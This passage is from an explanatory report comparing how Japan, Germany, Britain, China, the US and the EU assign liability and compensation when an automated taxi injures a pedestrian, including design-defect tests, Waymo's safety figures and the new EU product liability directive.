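German law is stricter on the keeper. Under section 7 of the road traffic law, Ben must show that the operation of the taxi caused his injuries. The keeper can avoid liability only by proving force majeure, which courts reserve for extraordinary outside events that even the greatest care could not have prevented. A software fault does not qualify because it comes from inside the car. Proving that the car had no defect would not help the taxi company either.

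This matters most when a pedestrian steps out too late for any car to stop. A Japanese keeper who could prove all three conditions would pay nothing. A German keeper would start out liable, but the court would reduce the payment according to how careless the pedestrian had been, in extreme cases to nothing. A child under ten normally bears no share of the blame in a road accident, so the keeper's insurer would usually pay in full.

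In return for making liability so strict, German law limits the amount. The usual limit is €5 million per crash for all deaths and injuries, and €1 million for damaged property. In 2017, legislators doubled both limits for damage caused by the use of an automated driving system at Level 3 or above, and in 2021 they extended the higher limits to their new rules for Level 4. In an ordinary crash, a victim whose losses exceed the limit can often prove that the driver was careless, and liability for carelessness has no limit, but when software was driving, there may be no careless person to sue.

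Ben's claim is far below either limit, and the law covers his bicycle too. The limits would matter if, for example, a driverless lorry ran into a street market and injured 40 people. If each lost €300,000, the total would be €12 million. Each would receive €250,000 under the €10 million limit and €125,000 under the ordinary one. To recover the rest, a victim would have to prove carelessness or a defect.

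German legislators also extended strict liability to slow driverless shuttles. Vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h are normally exempt, but the exemption does not apply to a Level 4 vehicle when it is driving itself.

Ben could claim directly from the taxi company's insurer, which must cover at least €7.5 million for injuries in one crash. The keeper of a Level 4 car must also insure the "technical supervisor", the person who monitors the car remotely and can switch it off.

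German law is less clear about hacking. Someone who uses a car without the keeper's knowledge or consent normally takes over the keeper's liability, unless the keeper's carelessness made that use possible. Legislators wrote this rule for joyriders. A court could apply it to a hacker, but the keeper could then face a dispute over how well the car's security worked. Ben could turn to a guarantee fund that German motor insurers run. It covers victims of uninsured and unidentified vehicles, and victims of deliberate harm that an insurer doesn't have to pay for.

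### Britain: the insurer pays

Britain had a harder problem than Japan or Germany because it has no general strict liability for vehicle keepers. A person hit by an ordinary car must prove that the driver was careless. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 therefore created a new liability for insurers. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate anyone who suffers damage as a result.

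Ben would have to prove only that the taxi was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident. Payment for his injuries has no upper limit. Property cover is limited to £1.2 million per accident and excludes the automated vehicle itself, but it would pay for a bicycle. If Ben had been careless, the insurer could reduce the payment, as in an ordinary claim.

There may still be disputes over the word "caused". If Ben had stepped out ten metres ahead of the taxi, the taxi's insurer could argue that he alone had caused the accident, and the Act sets no standard for how well the car had to drive. A British victim in that position may have a weaker claim than a German one.

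With a private car, the Act also makes it easier for Ben to know whom to claim from, because the same insurer covers both the person and the automated driving system. To win, though, he may still need to know which was driving, because he would have to prove carelessness if it was Anna.

The people in the car can claim as well. If the system crashes Anna's car and breaks her arm, her insurer must pay her, whereas Japan's compulsory insurance pays only for harm to others. There are two main situations in which Anna could receive less or nothing. If she was careless in letting the car start driving itself when it was not appropriate to do so, and this was the whole cause of the accident, the insurer owes her nothing. The other situation concerns software. The policy can limit or exclude payment to an insured person if the accident was a direct result of:

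- prohibited changes to the software that the insured person made or knew about
- a failure to install updates that the insured person knew, or should have known, were safety-critical.

An update is safety-critical if it would be unsafe to use the vehicle without it. Suppose Anna ignores warnings about such an update for a month. The old software then fails to recognise Ben, a pedestrian, and her car hits him and then a wall. The insurer can refuse to pay for Anna's injuries if the policy says so. It must still pay Ben in full, but it can then ask Anna to repay that money if her policy allows it, so ignoring the update could ruin her financially.

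The Act does not mention hackers. If a hacker corrupted the software but the car kept driving itself, the insurer would apparently still have to pay. If the hacker was steering, the car might not count as "driving itself", because the Act's definition excludes a vehicle controlled by an individual. Ben would then need to rely on the ordinary rules for stolen cars and untraced drivers, under which the payer is usually still an insurer or the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund.

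The Act makes the insurer liable, which leaves a gap when the car is uninsured. The law commissions recommended in 2022 that the government arrange compensation for people injured by uninsured automated vehicles. The insurer's liability also depends on the vehicle being officially recognised as automated, which will happen through the 2024 Act's authorisation scheme. Britain therefore has a law for cases like Ben's, but most of the public does not yet have access to the cars it covers.

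### China: existing law, and Shanghai's addition

China's highest court gave its first general guidance on disputes about artificial intelligence on 7 September 2026. Under the Supreme People's Court's *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), a person who causes harm with AI is liable only if at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise, as one does for road accidents. An Ranran (2026) reported in *读懂最高法新规* that the court told judges to apply the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law to automated cars as they would to other cars, and also to uphold claims against the producer or seller if a defect caused the accident.

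Officials at the court explained in a commentary published the same day that judges first decide how much each side in the accident is liable for. Judges then use the cause of the accident to decide who on the car's side finally bears the loss. The officials described this as the position until legislators pass a special rule.

The existing law is fairly generous to pedestrians. Compulsory insurance pays first, and the car's side is liable for the rest. A court can reduce the payment if the pedestrian was at fault, and the car's side pays no more than 10% if it was not at fault at all. But a court still has to decide what counts as fault by the car's side when nobody was driving, and the new guidance does not explain this.

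Compulsory insurance would cover only about 7% of Ben's losses. Wang Lina (2026), in *自动驾驶出事，找谁赔？*, gives the limits as 180,000 yuan for death or disability, 18,000 for medical costs and 2,000 for property. Ben would reach all three limits and receive 200,000 yuan, leaving 2.6 million to come from the taxi company or its commercial insurance. If the car's side was not at fault, the limits fall to about a tenth of these amounts, so even the compulsory payment can depend on who is found at fault.

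He Qihao, an insurance scholar whom Wang interviewed, said this system was unsuitable for automated cars. He thought the limits were too low and objected that the insurance excludes people inside the car, even though the software may be driving them. He also warned that deciding liability before paying would take much longer when algorithms and several companies were involved. The draft traffic law would extend compulsory insurance to automated cars, but it does not yet address his objections because it leaves the details to the State Council, China's cabinet.

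Shanghai has a partial solution. CleanTechnica's *China's Most Updated Autonomous Driving Framework Makes Both Carmakers & Operators* reports that when a vehicle causes an accident in autonomous mode there, the company operating it "shall first bear the corresponding compensation liability" and may then recover the money from the manufacturer or others. Ben would deal with the taxi company, even if the developer was clearly at fault. The city also requires these companies to carry insurance.

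The word "corresponding" appears to mean whatever liability the traffic laws impose, so Shanghai has settled who pays the victim first but not whether anyone has to pay, or how much. CleanTechnica also applies China's system to privately owned Level 4 cars. But Shanghai's city-wide measures, the *上海市智能网联汽车测试与应用管理办法* (2021), cover road tests, demonstrations and commercial operation at Levels 3 and 4, which does not obviously include everyday private driving. The Shanghai People's Congress' *Provisions of Pudong New Area of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Innovative* (2022) added local legislation for driverless vehicles, but only in that district.

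Tao Kaiyuan, a vice-president of the court, said it had deliberately left gaps where there was not yet a consensus. That is hard to reconcile with CleanTechnica's claim that China's liability system is the clearest in the world for Levels 4 and 5. One gap is how to divide responsibility between a defective automated car and the people using it. For assisted driving, the guidance lets a victim sue the driver and the producer together. Each pays a share, or half if nobody can tell how much each contributed. The guidance has no equivalent rule for automated driving. Zhang Li, a law dean whom An interviewed, thought this was because automated driving involves no driver, though he did not rule out some duty on people in the car to supervise it.

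Neither the court's guidance nor the Shanghai rule, as reported, deals specifically with hacking. The Civil Code makes a thief liable for a crash in a stolen car, and a judge might treat a hacker the same way. That would help Ben little if nobody could find the hacker. If the taxi was uninsured, the company would have to pay what the compulsory insurance would have covered, on top of its own liability. A public assistance fund can advance the cost of emergency treatment.

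### The United States: the victim usually has to prove fault

Most American states have no equivalent of the keeper in Japan or Germany. Ben would probably sue the taxi company and the developer together. He might argue that the taxi company was careless in testing the service, maintaining the car or supervising it remotely, and add a claim against the developer that the software was defective. He would have to prove that the carelessness or defect caused his injuries.

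If a human driver had failed to stop for him, proof would have been simple, because many courts treat breaking a traffic rule as carelessness or as strong evidence of it. Applying this to a driverless taxi requires someone to have broken the rule, and some states have passed laws that say who the driver is:

- In Florida, the engaged automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator.
- In Texas, the system's owner counts as the operator, but solely for deciding whether the car complied with traffic law.
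- In Tennessee, the system counts as the driver when a court decides whether the vehicle's owner is liable, provided the owner used it reasonably and followed the manufacturer's instructions.
- In Michigan, a manufacturer running certain approved fleets must assume liability for incidents in which the system is at fault.

These laws do less for victims than they appear to. Software has no money, so the Florida rule alone does not identify whom Ben can sue. The Texas rule identifies someone who can pay, but a court would have to decide whether a rule about traffic compliance also helps to prove carelessness in a claim for damages. The Tennessee rule mainly protects owners. It leaves these cases to product liability and ordinary injury law, which Ben would have relied on without it. Michigan's law comes closest to guaranteeing payment, but someone must still establish that the system was at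 fault.

About a dozen states also have "no-fault" insurance, which pays some medical costs and lost wages regardless of who was to blame. In New York, a pedestrian can normally get up to $50,000 from the insurer of the car that hit them. Ben would receive $50,000 of his $400,000 fairly quickly and have to sue for the rest. The victim's own carelessness reduces the damages in most states, but in a few, including Maryland and Virginia, it can block a claim entirely.

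American law usually sets no upper limit on compensation for a road injury, and juries can award large sums. How much Ben could collect depends on who hit him. A large robotaxi company can easily pay $400,000 and has good reason to settle before a trial exposes its internal documents. In October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, which dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million, and no court had to decide how much of the injury was its fault. A privately owned car might carry much less insurance. The ordinary minimum in Texas is $30,000 per injured person. If the owner carried only that, Ben would have to seek the other $370,000 from the owner's savings or by suing the manufacturer.

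Ben's claim would be harder still if the taxi had been hacked. He would have to find the hacker, or prove that the taxi's weak security was a defect or the result of carelessness. If the taxi had no insurance and Ben owned a car, he might be able to use the "uninsured motorist" cover in his own motor policy, if he had bought it. Some states, including New York, have funds for people without such cover. Otherwise he would depend on his health insurance, which does not replace lost wages.

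### What insurers want

Insurers have generally supported systems in which motor insurance pays first. The Association of British Insurers backed the 2018 Act's approach, and its German counterpart, the GDV, has defended keeper liability for automated cars. The Japanese association explained its preference in more detail when Yokota compared keeper liability with two alternatives from Goto's talk.

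One alternative was to abolish or weaken the keeper's liability and hold the manufacturer responsible instead. Goto thought this would give manufacturers the most reliable reason to prevent accidents. Yokota worried about the service victims would receive. Motor insurers settle most claims out of court, and he doubted they could do this as well under product liability law, especially if somebody first had to decide whether the car was defective. Sato added that some carmakers have no product liability insurance and would probably fight claims to the end. Even if the law required the manufacturer to disprove a defect, Ben might wait a long time for compensation.

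The other was a public fund that manufacturers would pay for, similar to Japan's scheme for vaccine injuries. Nakahara, a civil lawyer on the panel, thought its great advantage was that victims could apply at a government office instead of going to court. But such funds usually limit their payments. Goto recalled a figure of ¥40 million for a death caused by a vaccine, whereas most Japanese motor policies have no limit. Takahashi also asked why victims of automated cars should get full compensation from a public scheme when victims of crime or natural disasters do not.

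On these grounds, Yokota judged that victims would be no worse off than today if the keeper stayed liable, but might be worse off under either alternative. He is probably right about speed. But he compared only how victims would be treated and left out accident prevention, the main attraction of making manufacturers responsible. The association's members also sell the policies that keepers buy, so they would lose business if liability moved elsewhere.

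Inadani, who had already asked the panel to consider strict liability for companies, expected that an effective system for investigating accidents in Japan would remove much of the delay in claims against manufacturers. Takahashi thought it unfair to sue a company that had no control over how its taxi drove, but accepted that keeper liability was the most effective option for victims. On fairness, Goto argued that an insured keeper pays premiums rather than damages, and that premiums should fall if automated cars crash less often.

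Insurers want the car's data whatever the system. After an ordinary crash, they can ask the driver what happened, but a Level 4 taxi may have had nobody in it. Yokota said that Japanese insurers and carmakers were arranging to share recorded data after Level 3 crashes, and he wanted the same for Level 4. He also asked for guidelines that would let insurers judge simple cases quickly and save full investigations for difficult ones. He warned that without such guidelines, payments could slow down as automated cars became more common.

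### Ben's claim under each system

| | Whom Ben claims against | What he must prove | What he can recover | If the taxi was hacked | If the taxi was uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | The keeper or its insurer | That the car's operation injured him; the keeper must prove all three conditions to escape | Full injury losses from the keeper; compulsory insurance pays up to ¥30 million for a death, and voluntary cover is usually unlimited | A state scheme pays up to the compulsory limits, unless the keeper neglected security or maintenance | The keeper is liable; the state scheme pays up to the compulsory limits |
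| **Germany** | The keeper or its insurer | That the car's operation injured him | Up to €10 million per crash for all injuries and €2 million for property; more if he proves carelessness | Unclear whether the keeper or only the hacker is liable; a guarantee fund may pay | The keeper is liable; the guarantee fund may pay |
| **Britain, once the taxi is authorised** | The insurer | That the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident | Full injury losses; up to £1.2 million per accident for property | The insurer apparently pays if the car was still driving itself; otherwise the rules on stolen cars and untraced drivers apply | The 2018 Act gives no claim against an insurer; the law commissions recommended separate arrangements |
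| **Shanghai** | The service operator, after compulsory insurance | That the car injured him; fault affects the amount | Up to 200,000 yuan from compulsory insurance, then the operator's share of the rest | No specific rule | The operator pays; a fund can advance emergency treatment costs |
| **United States, in most states** | The service operator, the developer or both | Carelessness or a defect, and that it caused the injury | Usually no legal limit, but in practice what the defendant and its insurer can pay | He must prove that poor security was careless or defective, or find the hacker | His own insurance or, in some states, a fund |

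## When driving software counts as defective

Ben only has to prove that the taxi's software was defective if the law gives him no easier claim or the keeper's money runs out. But an insurer that has paid him will usually need to prove a defect to recover anything from the manufacturer under product liability.

As with the faulty brakes, whoever brings the claim must show that a defect caused the injury. American courts sort defects by where the mistake lies. A camera fitted at the wrong angle in the factory is a manufacturing defect, because the car departs from its own design. If the design is unsafe, every car built to it has the problem. A company can also be liable for failing to warn people about a risk. Computers copy software exactly, so a mistake in driving software will nearly always be in the design.

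A crash alone does not prove that the design was defective, since no car can avoid every crash. A court therefore has to compare the software with something, most obviously a human driver. It could compare the two over the few seconds before the taxi hit Ben or over millions of miles, and the results can differ.

### Why safer software still makes bad mistakes

People often crash because they are tired, drunk, distracted or going too fast. The Japanese panel's secretariat attributed 77% of the country's fatal accidents in 2022 (1,971 of 2,550) to driver error, according to the minutes in the Digital Agency's *Third Meeting of the Sub-Working Group on Examining a Framework* (2024). Software could avoid most of those accidents and still miss something any sober adult would notice.

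Programs that learn from examples can fail in unfamiliar situations. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, mention overloaded mobile networks and power cuts that disable traffic lights. Either could confuse hundreds of cars at once.

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, also describe a crash based on one that a robotaxi company reported in California in 2022. An automated car was turning left at night across the path of an oncoming car, which was speeding in a lane marked for turns only. The software predicted that the other driver would slow down and turn, so it went ahead. When he kept going straight, it stopped the automated car in his path, and the collision caused several injuries. A careful driver would probably have waited a few seconds for him to pass. But the speeding driver was also to blame, so a company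 that counted only crashes that were mainly its fault could leave this one out of its safety record.

### Fujita's two tests

Fujita, a University of Tokyo professor, explained the two possible comparisons to the Japanese panel at the meeting where Hatano presented JAMA's requests. He simplified the problem by assuming that the program had no ordinary bugs and that its user had done nothing wrong. This left the case of a program that is much safer than people overall but has caused an accident that a person would have avoided.

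Under Fujita's first test, a court examines what the car did just before the accident. If a human driver would have been negligent to do the same, the program was defective. Under the second test, the court looks at how well the program could be expected to prevent accidents in general. A program that is significantly safer than human drivers is not defective just because it handled one situation badly. Fujita left open how much safer it would have to be.

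Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance and a manufacturer's system would have 20. A careful human would have avoided five of those 20, but not the other 15, which resemble the case of the pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead. Each crash injures one person, who loses $400,000, as Ben did.

| | Judging the manoeuvre | Judging the program |
|---|---|---|
| Victims of the five avoidable crashes | The manufacturer pays them | The manufacturer owes them nothing |
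| Victims of the other 15 | The manufacturer owes them nothing | The manufacturer owes them nothing |
| Manufacturer's bill | $2 million | Nothing |
| Fujita's objection | Keepers must answer for driving they cannot control | Victims lose a claim they would have had against a careless human |

The first objection comes from Japan's compensation law, under which a keeper can escape liability only by proving, among other things, that the car had no defect. Under the first test, owners could rely on the program but would have to guarantee how it drives. Fujita found this understandable for a local bus company but hard to justify for a private owner, and feared it would discourage people from using automated cars.

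The second test removes that problem but creates one for victims. Although the system saves about 80 people from injury, the five whom a careful driver would not have injured get nothing from the manufacturer. Fujita thought the public might not accept this. He suggested combining the test, which might need legislation, with a guarantee that victims would receive at least what compulsory insurance pays.

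Takahashi replied that the existing state scheme's limits fall far short of typical losses, which he put at ¥60 million to ¥100 million. Yokota, for the insurers, added that victims have to pay for their treatment before they apply to the scheme.

Sato was less troubled, because he expected the keeper to remain liable to the victim under either test. Under Japanese law, the keeper would remain liable in a case like Ben's, where he could not meet all three conditions for escaping liability. The choice of test would then mainly affect whether the keeper's insurer could recover its $2 million from the manufacturer for the five avoidable crashes.

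Inadani preferred the second test. He said that making AI drive like a human tends to worsen its performance, and he wanted regulators to set numerical safety standards and keep them up to date. Suppose engineers could prevent all five avoidable crashes by making the car brake for every shape it was unsure about, but drivers behind then hit it ten more times. The total would rise from 20 crashes to 25. If courts blamed the drivers behind, as they often do, the manufacturer would no longer owe anything, even though more people got hurt. Koopman and Widen also worry about this pattern, and want companies to show that their cars do better than human drivers both in the crashes they cause and in crashes overall.

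The second test can also weaken a manufacturer's incentive to improve its system. Once the system comfortably passes, the manufacturer saves nothing in damages by preventing the five avoidable crashes. Inadani's rising standards would help if regulators raised them quickly enough.

Fujita also mentioned a problem with proving causation but did not pursue it. If the standard allowed only 15 crashes and the software had 20, the software would be defective, but nobody could say which five of the 20 victims were injured because it fell short of the standard.

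In practice the two legal tests may often give similar results. Sato, who also leaned towards the second, pointed out that if a human driver could have avoided an accident, the developer could probably have foreseen it and tested for it in simulation. A program that failed in that simulation could be defective under either legal test. That seems right for familiar dangers such as a child running into the road. It works less well for an odd combination of glare, roadworks and a badly parked lorry, which a person might handle by common sense but no test designer had imagined.

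### Design defects in American courts

American courts mostly use two tests for a defective design. Under one, the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Jurors could easily decide that nobody expects a taxi to drive into a pedestrian on a green signal. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to designs that people can judge from everyday experience. A manufacturer would argue that jurors have no everyday experience of how driving software should interpret sensor data.

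The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with the cost of making it safer. Many states expect the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the injury. The thermal cameras in the earlier example would be a strong candidate because they prevented more harm than they cost.

This test differs from both of Fujita's. It can require more than a careful human could do, because a thermal camera might detect a pedestrian in the dark whom no driver could have seen, so some victims of the other 15 crashes might win. But victims of the five avoidable crashes could lose if every change that would have saved them made the car more dangerous in other situations.

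Proving this about software is expensive. Ben's expert might have to show that a different version would have recognised him without causing new crashes, which could require the developer's simulator. If the developer later fixes the problem with an update, Ben will want to use the update to show the jury that a safer version was possible. Federal courts generally do not allow evidence of later repairs to prove a defect, but they may allow it if the company disputes that a safer version was feasible.

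Ben might avoid some of this expense. Many courts let jurors infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only when something is wrong with the product. He could argue that a properly working taxi does not hit people on crossings. The developer would answer that the software worked as designed and that every driver, human or not, sometimes makes a mistake.

Brookings' *Products liability and driverless cars* argued that, with a few narrow exceptions, existing American law could handle such questions without broad new liability statutes. The doctrines do seem flexible enough, but many claims would be too small to justify the cost of expert evidence.

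### Judging the fleet and warning the buyer

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, also thinks existing American law is adequate for automated cars. His detailed 2017 argument, which NYU Law's *Rules of the Road* describes for general readers, starts from the fact that a single operating system drives the whole fleet. He concludes that when the system is working properly, a court should judge its design by the fleet's record, whatever the circumstances of the particular crash.

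Geistfeld proposed that a manufacturer would meet its duty to design the system reasonably safely if testing before sale showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. The manufacturer would still have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by telling them the car's annual insurance premium. He wanted federal regulators to adopt both requirements so that manufacturers would face the same rules in every state.

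The system in the example is five times as safe as human drivers, so it would pass. The manufacturer would owe nothing for any of the 20 crashes unless something had malfunctioned. Geistfeld would keep strict liability for broken hardware, programming errors and, in most cases, hacking.

Ben's right to compensation would then depend on what counts as a programming error. Takahashi told the Japanese panel that real mistakes include entering the wrong number or the wrong unit. If an engineer typed a distance in feet where the program expected metres, Geistfeld's rule would make the manufacturer pay. But if the program failed to recognise Ben because it had been trained on too few pictures of people pushing bicycles, a court could call that an error or treat it as the ordinary imperfection of a system that had passed its test.

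The warning is also of little use to Ben. A buyer can learn something valuable about a car from a premium of $900 instead of $400, but Ben did not choose the car that hit him. Geistfeld deals with part of this problem by letting bystanders sue a manufacturer for negligence if it designed the system to protect them less carefully than it protects its customers.

A fleet average can also hide who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves road deaths, but the people it still kills are all children getting on or off school buses. In another of their examples, the driving software makes the car less safe, but the car could still be safer than the average conventional vehicle because it has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Geistfeld's test therefore needs a fair comparison group as well as a numerical threshold.

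### Treating the computer as a driver

*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) suggests that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". If a computer driver drove negligently, the victim could sue the manufacturer for negligence, much as they could sue a careless person. The computer driver would be held to the standard of a reasonable driver, not an average one (Koopman, 2023, *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*).

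Ben would only have to show that a reasonable driver would have stopped for him. He could do that with witnesses, video and the traffic signal's records, without asking anyone to explain the software. The manufacturer could also use the ordinary defences. For example, if Ben had walked out against a red signal, a court could reduce or refuse his compensation because of his own carelessness.

Under the proposal, the US federal government would still regulate vehicles and the states would still regulate drivers. Product liability would also remain available for its more usual purposes. Koopman thinks product liability is a poor way to settle everyday crashes and that using it for them would disrupt the legal system more than the proposal would.

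Koopman and Widen argue that a good overall record is no defence, because the law does not allow human drivers to use one. Someone who saves 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A clean record might affect a human driver's sentence, but not whether he was guilty.

In the example, victims of the five avoidable crashes would receive compensation and victims of the other 15 would not, as under Fujita's first test. But the manufacturer would pay instead of the keeper, which removes Fujita's objection about private owners. The cost also looks bearable. The manufacturer would owe $2 million, compared with the $24 million that drivers' insurers would have owed if careless drivers had caused 60 of the original 100 crashes.

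Inadani's concern remains, since a developer could still reduce its liability by making the software drive more like a human and less safely. A human standard can also be too lenient. Suppose a lidar sensor detects someone lying on a dark road whom no driver could have seen, but the software ignores the signal. A reasonable human would have hit that person too, so the victim might have to rely on product liability and prove that the design was defective. Widen and Koopman's proposal is still more practical for crashes like Ben's, because a victim can argue about a red light much more cheaply than about a fleet's safety record, and the manufacturer still benefits from every crash its system prevents.

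### What Waymo's record can prove

Waymo publishes the most detailed safety figures of any driverless taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

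| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Estimated number avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% | 36 |

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 182 crashes, instead of the 1,023 expected of human drivers over the same distance. The reduction varied by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected of human drivers, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with about 169.

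The company counts its own crashes from reports that federal law requires. Its figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic data for the same counties, and it adjusts them because its taxis spend more time in some parts of a city than others. It also raises the human injury figure because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that last adjustment, the 82% reduction would be roughly 74%.

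The figures cover surface streets but not freeways. They also exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when a cyclist swerves to avoid one and falls. Waymo's cars have driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. At the American average of one death per 74 million miles, which Koopman and Widen cite, human drivers would have had about four deaths over that distance, so one or two fatal crashes could change the result considerably.

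The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted people and those in old cars. The car's age seems to matter little. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars generally and 90% fewer than those built between 2018 and 2021. Comparing Waymo with attentive drivers is harder, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while paying attention. Waymo has instead reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

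An independent study supports the main finding. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers judged from written descriptions which incidents were serious enough to count. They could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not publish their mileage.

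These results would probably satisfy Geistfeld's test for the fleet as a whole. An 82% reduction makes Waymo more than five times as safe as the human average, and a 68% reduction makes it about three times as safe. But the IIHS figures varied by city. Crashes were 76% less frequent in Phoenix but only 35% less frequent in San Francisco, where Waymo was about one and a half times as safe, below the test's threshold of twice as safe. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human one. A court using Geistfeld's threshold would have to decide which cities, years and types of crash to include. His test also relies on evidence from before the cars go on sale, but these figures come from a service already carrying passengers.

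The important figure for Fujita's first test, or for the computer driver, is how many of the roughly 182 injury crashes a careful human would have avoided, the real equivalent of the five in the example. Nobody has published it. Waymo does not report fault, which it calls a legal determination. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS paper behind the announcement, comes closer, finding that driverless cars were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. This suggests that the number is small, but it would not help a company defend a crash that a careful human would have avoided.

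Waymo does not present the figures as proof that its cars are reasonably safe. It uses a separate safety case to decide whether to release new software.

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's 1985 product liability directive left some doubt about whether software was a product. The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) sets out the full text of the replacement, Directive 2024/2853. The new directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older cars normally stay under the old rules, although an update that substantially changes a car could bring it under the new ones.

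Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs in the car or on a remote server. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points out that a company that develops software, including AI, counts as its manufacturer. If a carmaker installs another company's defective driving software, Ben can claim his full losses from either company without waiting for them to agree on their shares.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This definition leaves open which of Fujita's tests applies, because people might be entitled to expect that an automated taxi will stop for a pedestrian on a green signal, or only that automated taxis will rarely crash. A court must consider all the circumstances, including how people can be expected to use the product and whether it keeps learning after sale. A better version released later does not by itself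 make the earlier one defective.

The manufacturer's responsibility now lasts longer. Suppose Anna buys an automated car in January 2027. In March 2028 the manufacturer sends an update that makes the software worse at recognising bicycles, and in April the car hits Ben. Under the old directive, the manufacturer could argue that the car had no defect when it first went on the market. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software or updates under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the car safe. If Anna did not install a safety update that the manufacturer had supplied, the manufacturer would generally not be liable for that failure.

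Japanese law still judges whether a product is defective as of the time it was delivered, a rule that Fujita described to the panel as settled. Inadani wanted courts to be able to find a defect that appeared after delivery, when a program that had passed its tests behaved in an unintended way on the road.

The directive also deals with evidence. Once Ben has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Ben still has to prove the defect, but the court must presume one if:

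- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- he shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- he shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal or foreseeable use.

The first presumption would put pressure on a company that could not find its crash data, as Tesla said it could not in *Benavides*. The second could make technical standards very important. If the EU makes the new UN standard binding, Ben could argue that a taxi that failed to brake for him was not as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer would reply that this benchmark applies to the system as a whole, and that one crash cannot show a breach. The two sides would then be arguing over Fujita's two tests again, this time as a question of how to read a vehicle regulation. The third presumption may be simpler for Ben to use, if the court accepts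 that driving into someone on a crossing without braking is an obvious malfunction.

If none of these applies, a court must still presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and Ben shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of the presumptions. Goto and Takahashi had both suggested going further in Japan by making manufacturers disprove a defect from the start.

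A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. Where it applies, a developer might use it for a strange failure in self-learning software. The developer would have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect even with the most advanced knowledge available, which is harder than showing that its own engineers missed it.

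EU countries must put the directive into effect through national laws, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the deadline as 9 December 2026. A victim generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If Ben's country missed the deadline, its courts would therefore have to apply the old law, interpreting it to fit the directive as far as its wording allowed.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sued over AI on the basis of fault. The European Commission put it forward in 2022. It would sometimes have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness caused what an AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims that a taxi company was careless therefore still depend on national law. The withdrawal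 matters less to road victims in countries with strict keeper liability, such as Germany.

### Japan's panel on AI liability

Japan's Product Liability Act covers manufactured goods, so it applies to driving software only as part of a car or another physical product. The 2024 panel asked for more work on how the Act should apply to software, and the government has since begun a wider review. A new panel of 12 experts, chaired by University of Tokyo professor Joji Shishido, first met at the Digital Agency on 24 November 2026 to discuss liability for AI and compensation for the harm it causes, according to *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). The panel hopes to report as early as June 2027.

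The panel is mainly concerned with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping and booking travel. If an agent buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel room, current law does not make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister for digital transformation, told the meeting that he wanted to avoid "a vacuum of responsibility". Japan's keeper liability already protects most road victims, but if the panel recommends treating software as a product in its own right, as the EU has done, a keeper's insurer could find it easier to recover its payout from a developer that had supplied only the code.

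## How the cost is shared among companies, insurers and the state

Once Ben has his $400,000, the taxi company's insurer has to decide whether to try to get the money back, which affects the companies but not Ben. Goto's defence of keeper liability in Japan depended on insurers recovering money from the manufacturers whose cars cause crashes. In 2018 the transport ministry's panel asked for a mechanism to make such recovery work. The ministry's Automated Driving Working Group (2025) restated that aim in *自動運転ワーキンググループ 中間とりまとめ*, then concentrated on which companies in a robotaxi business count as the keeper.

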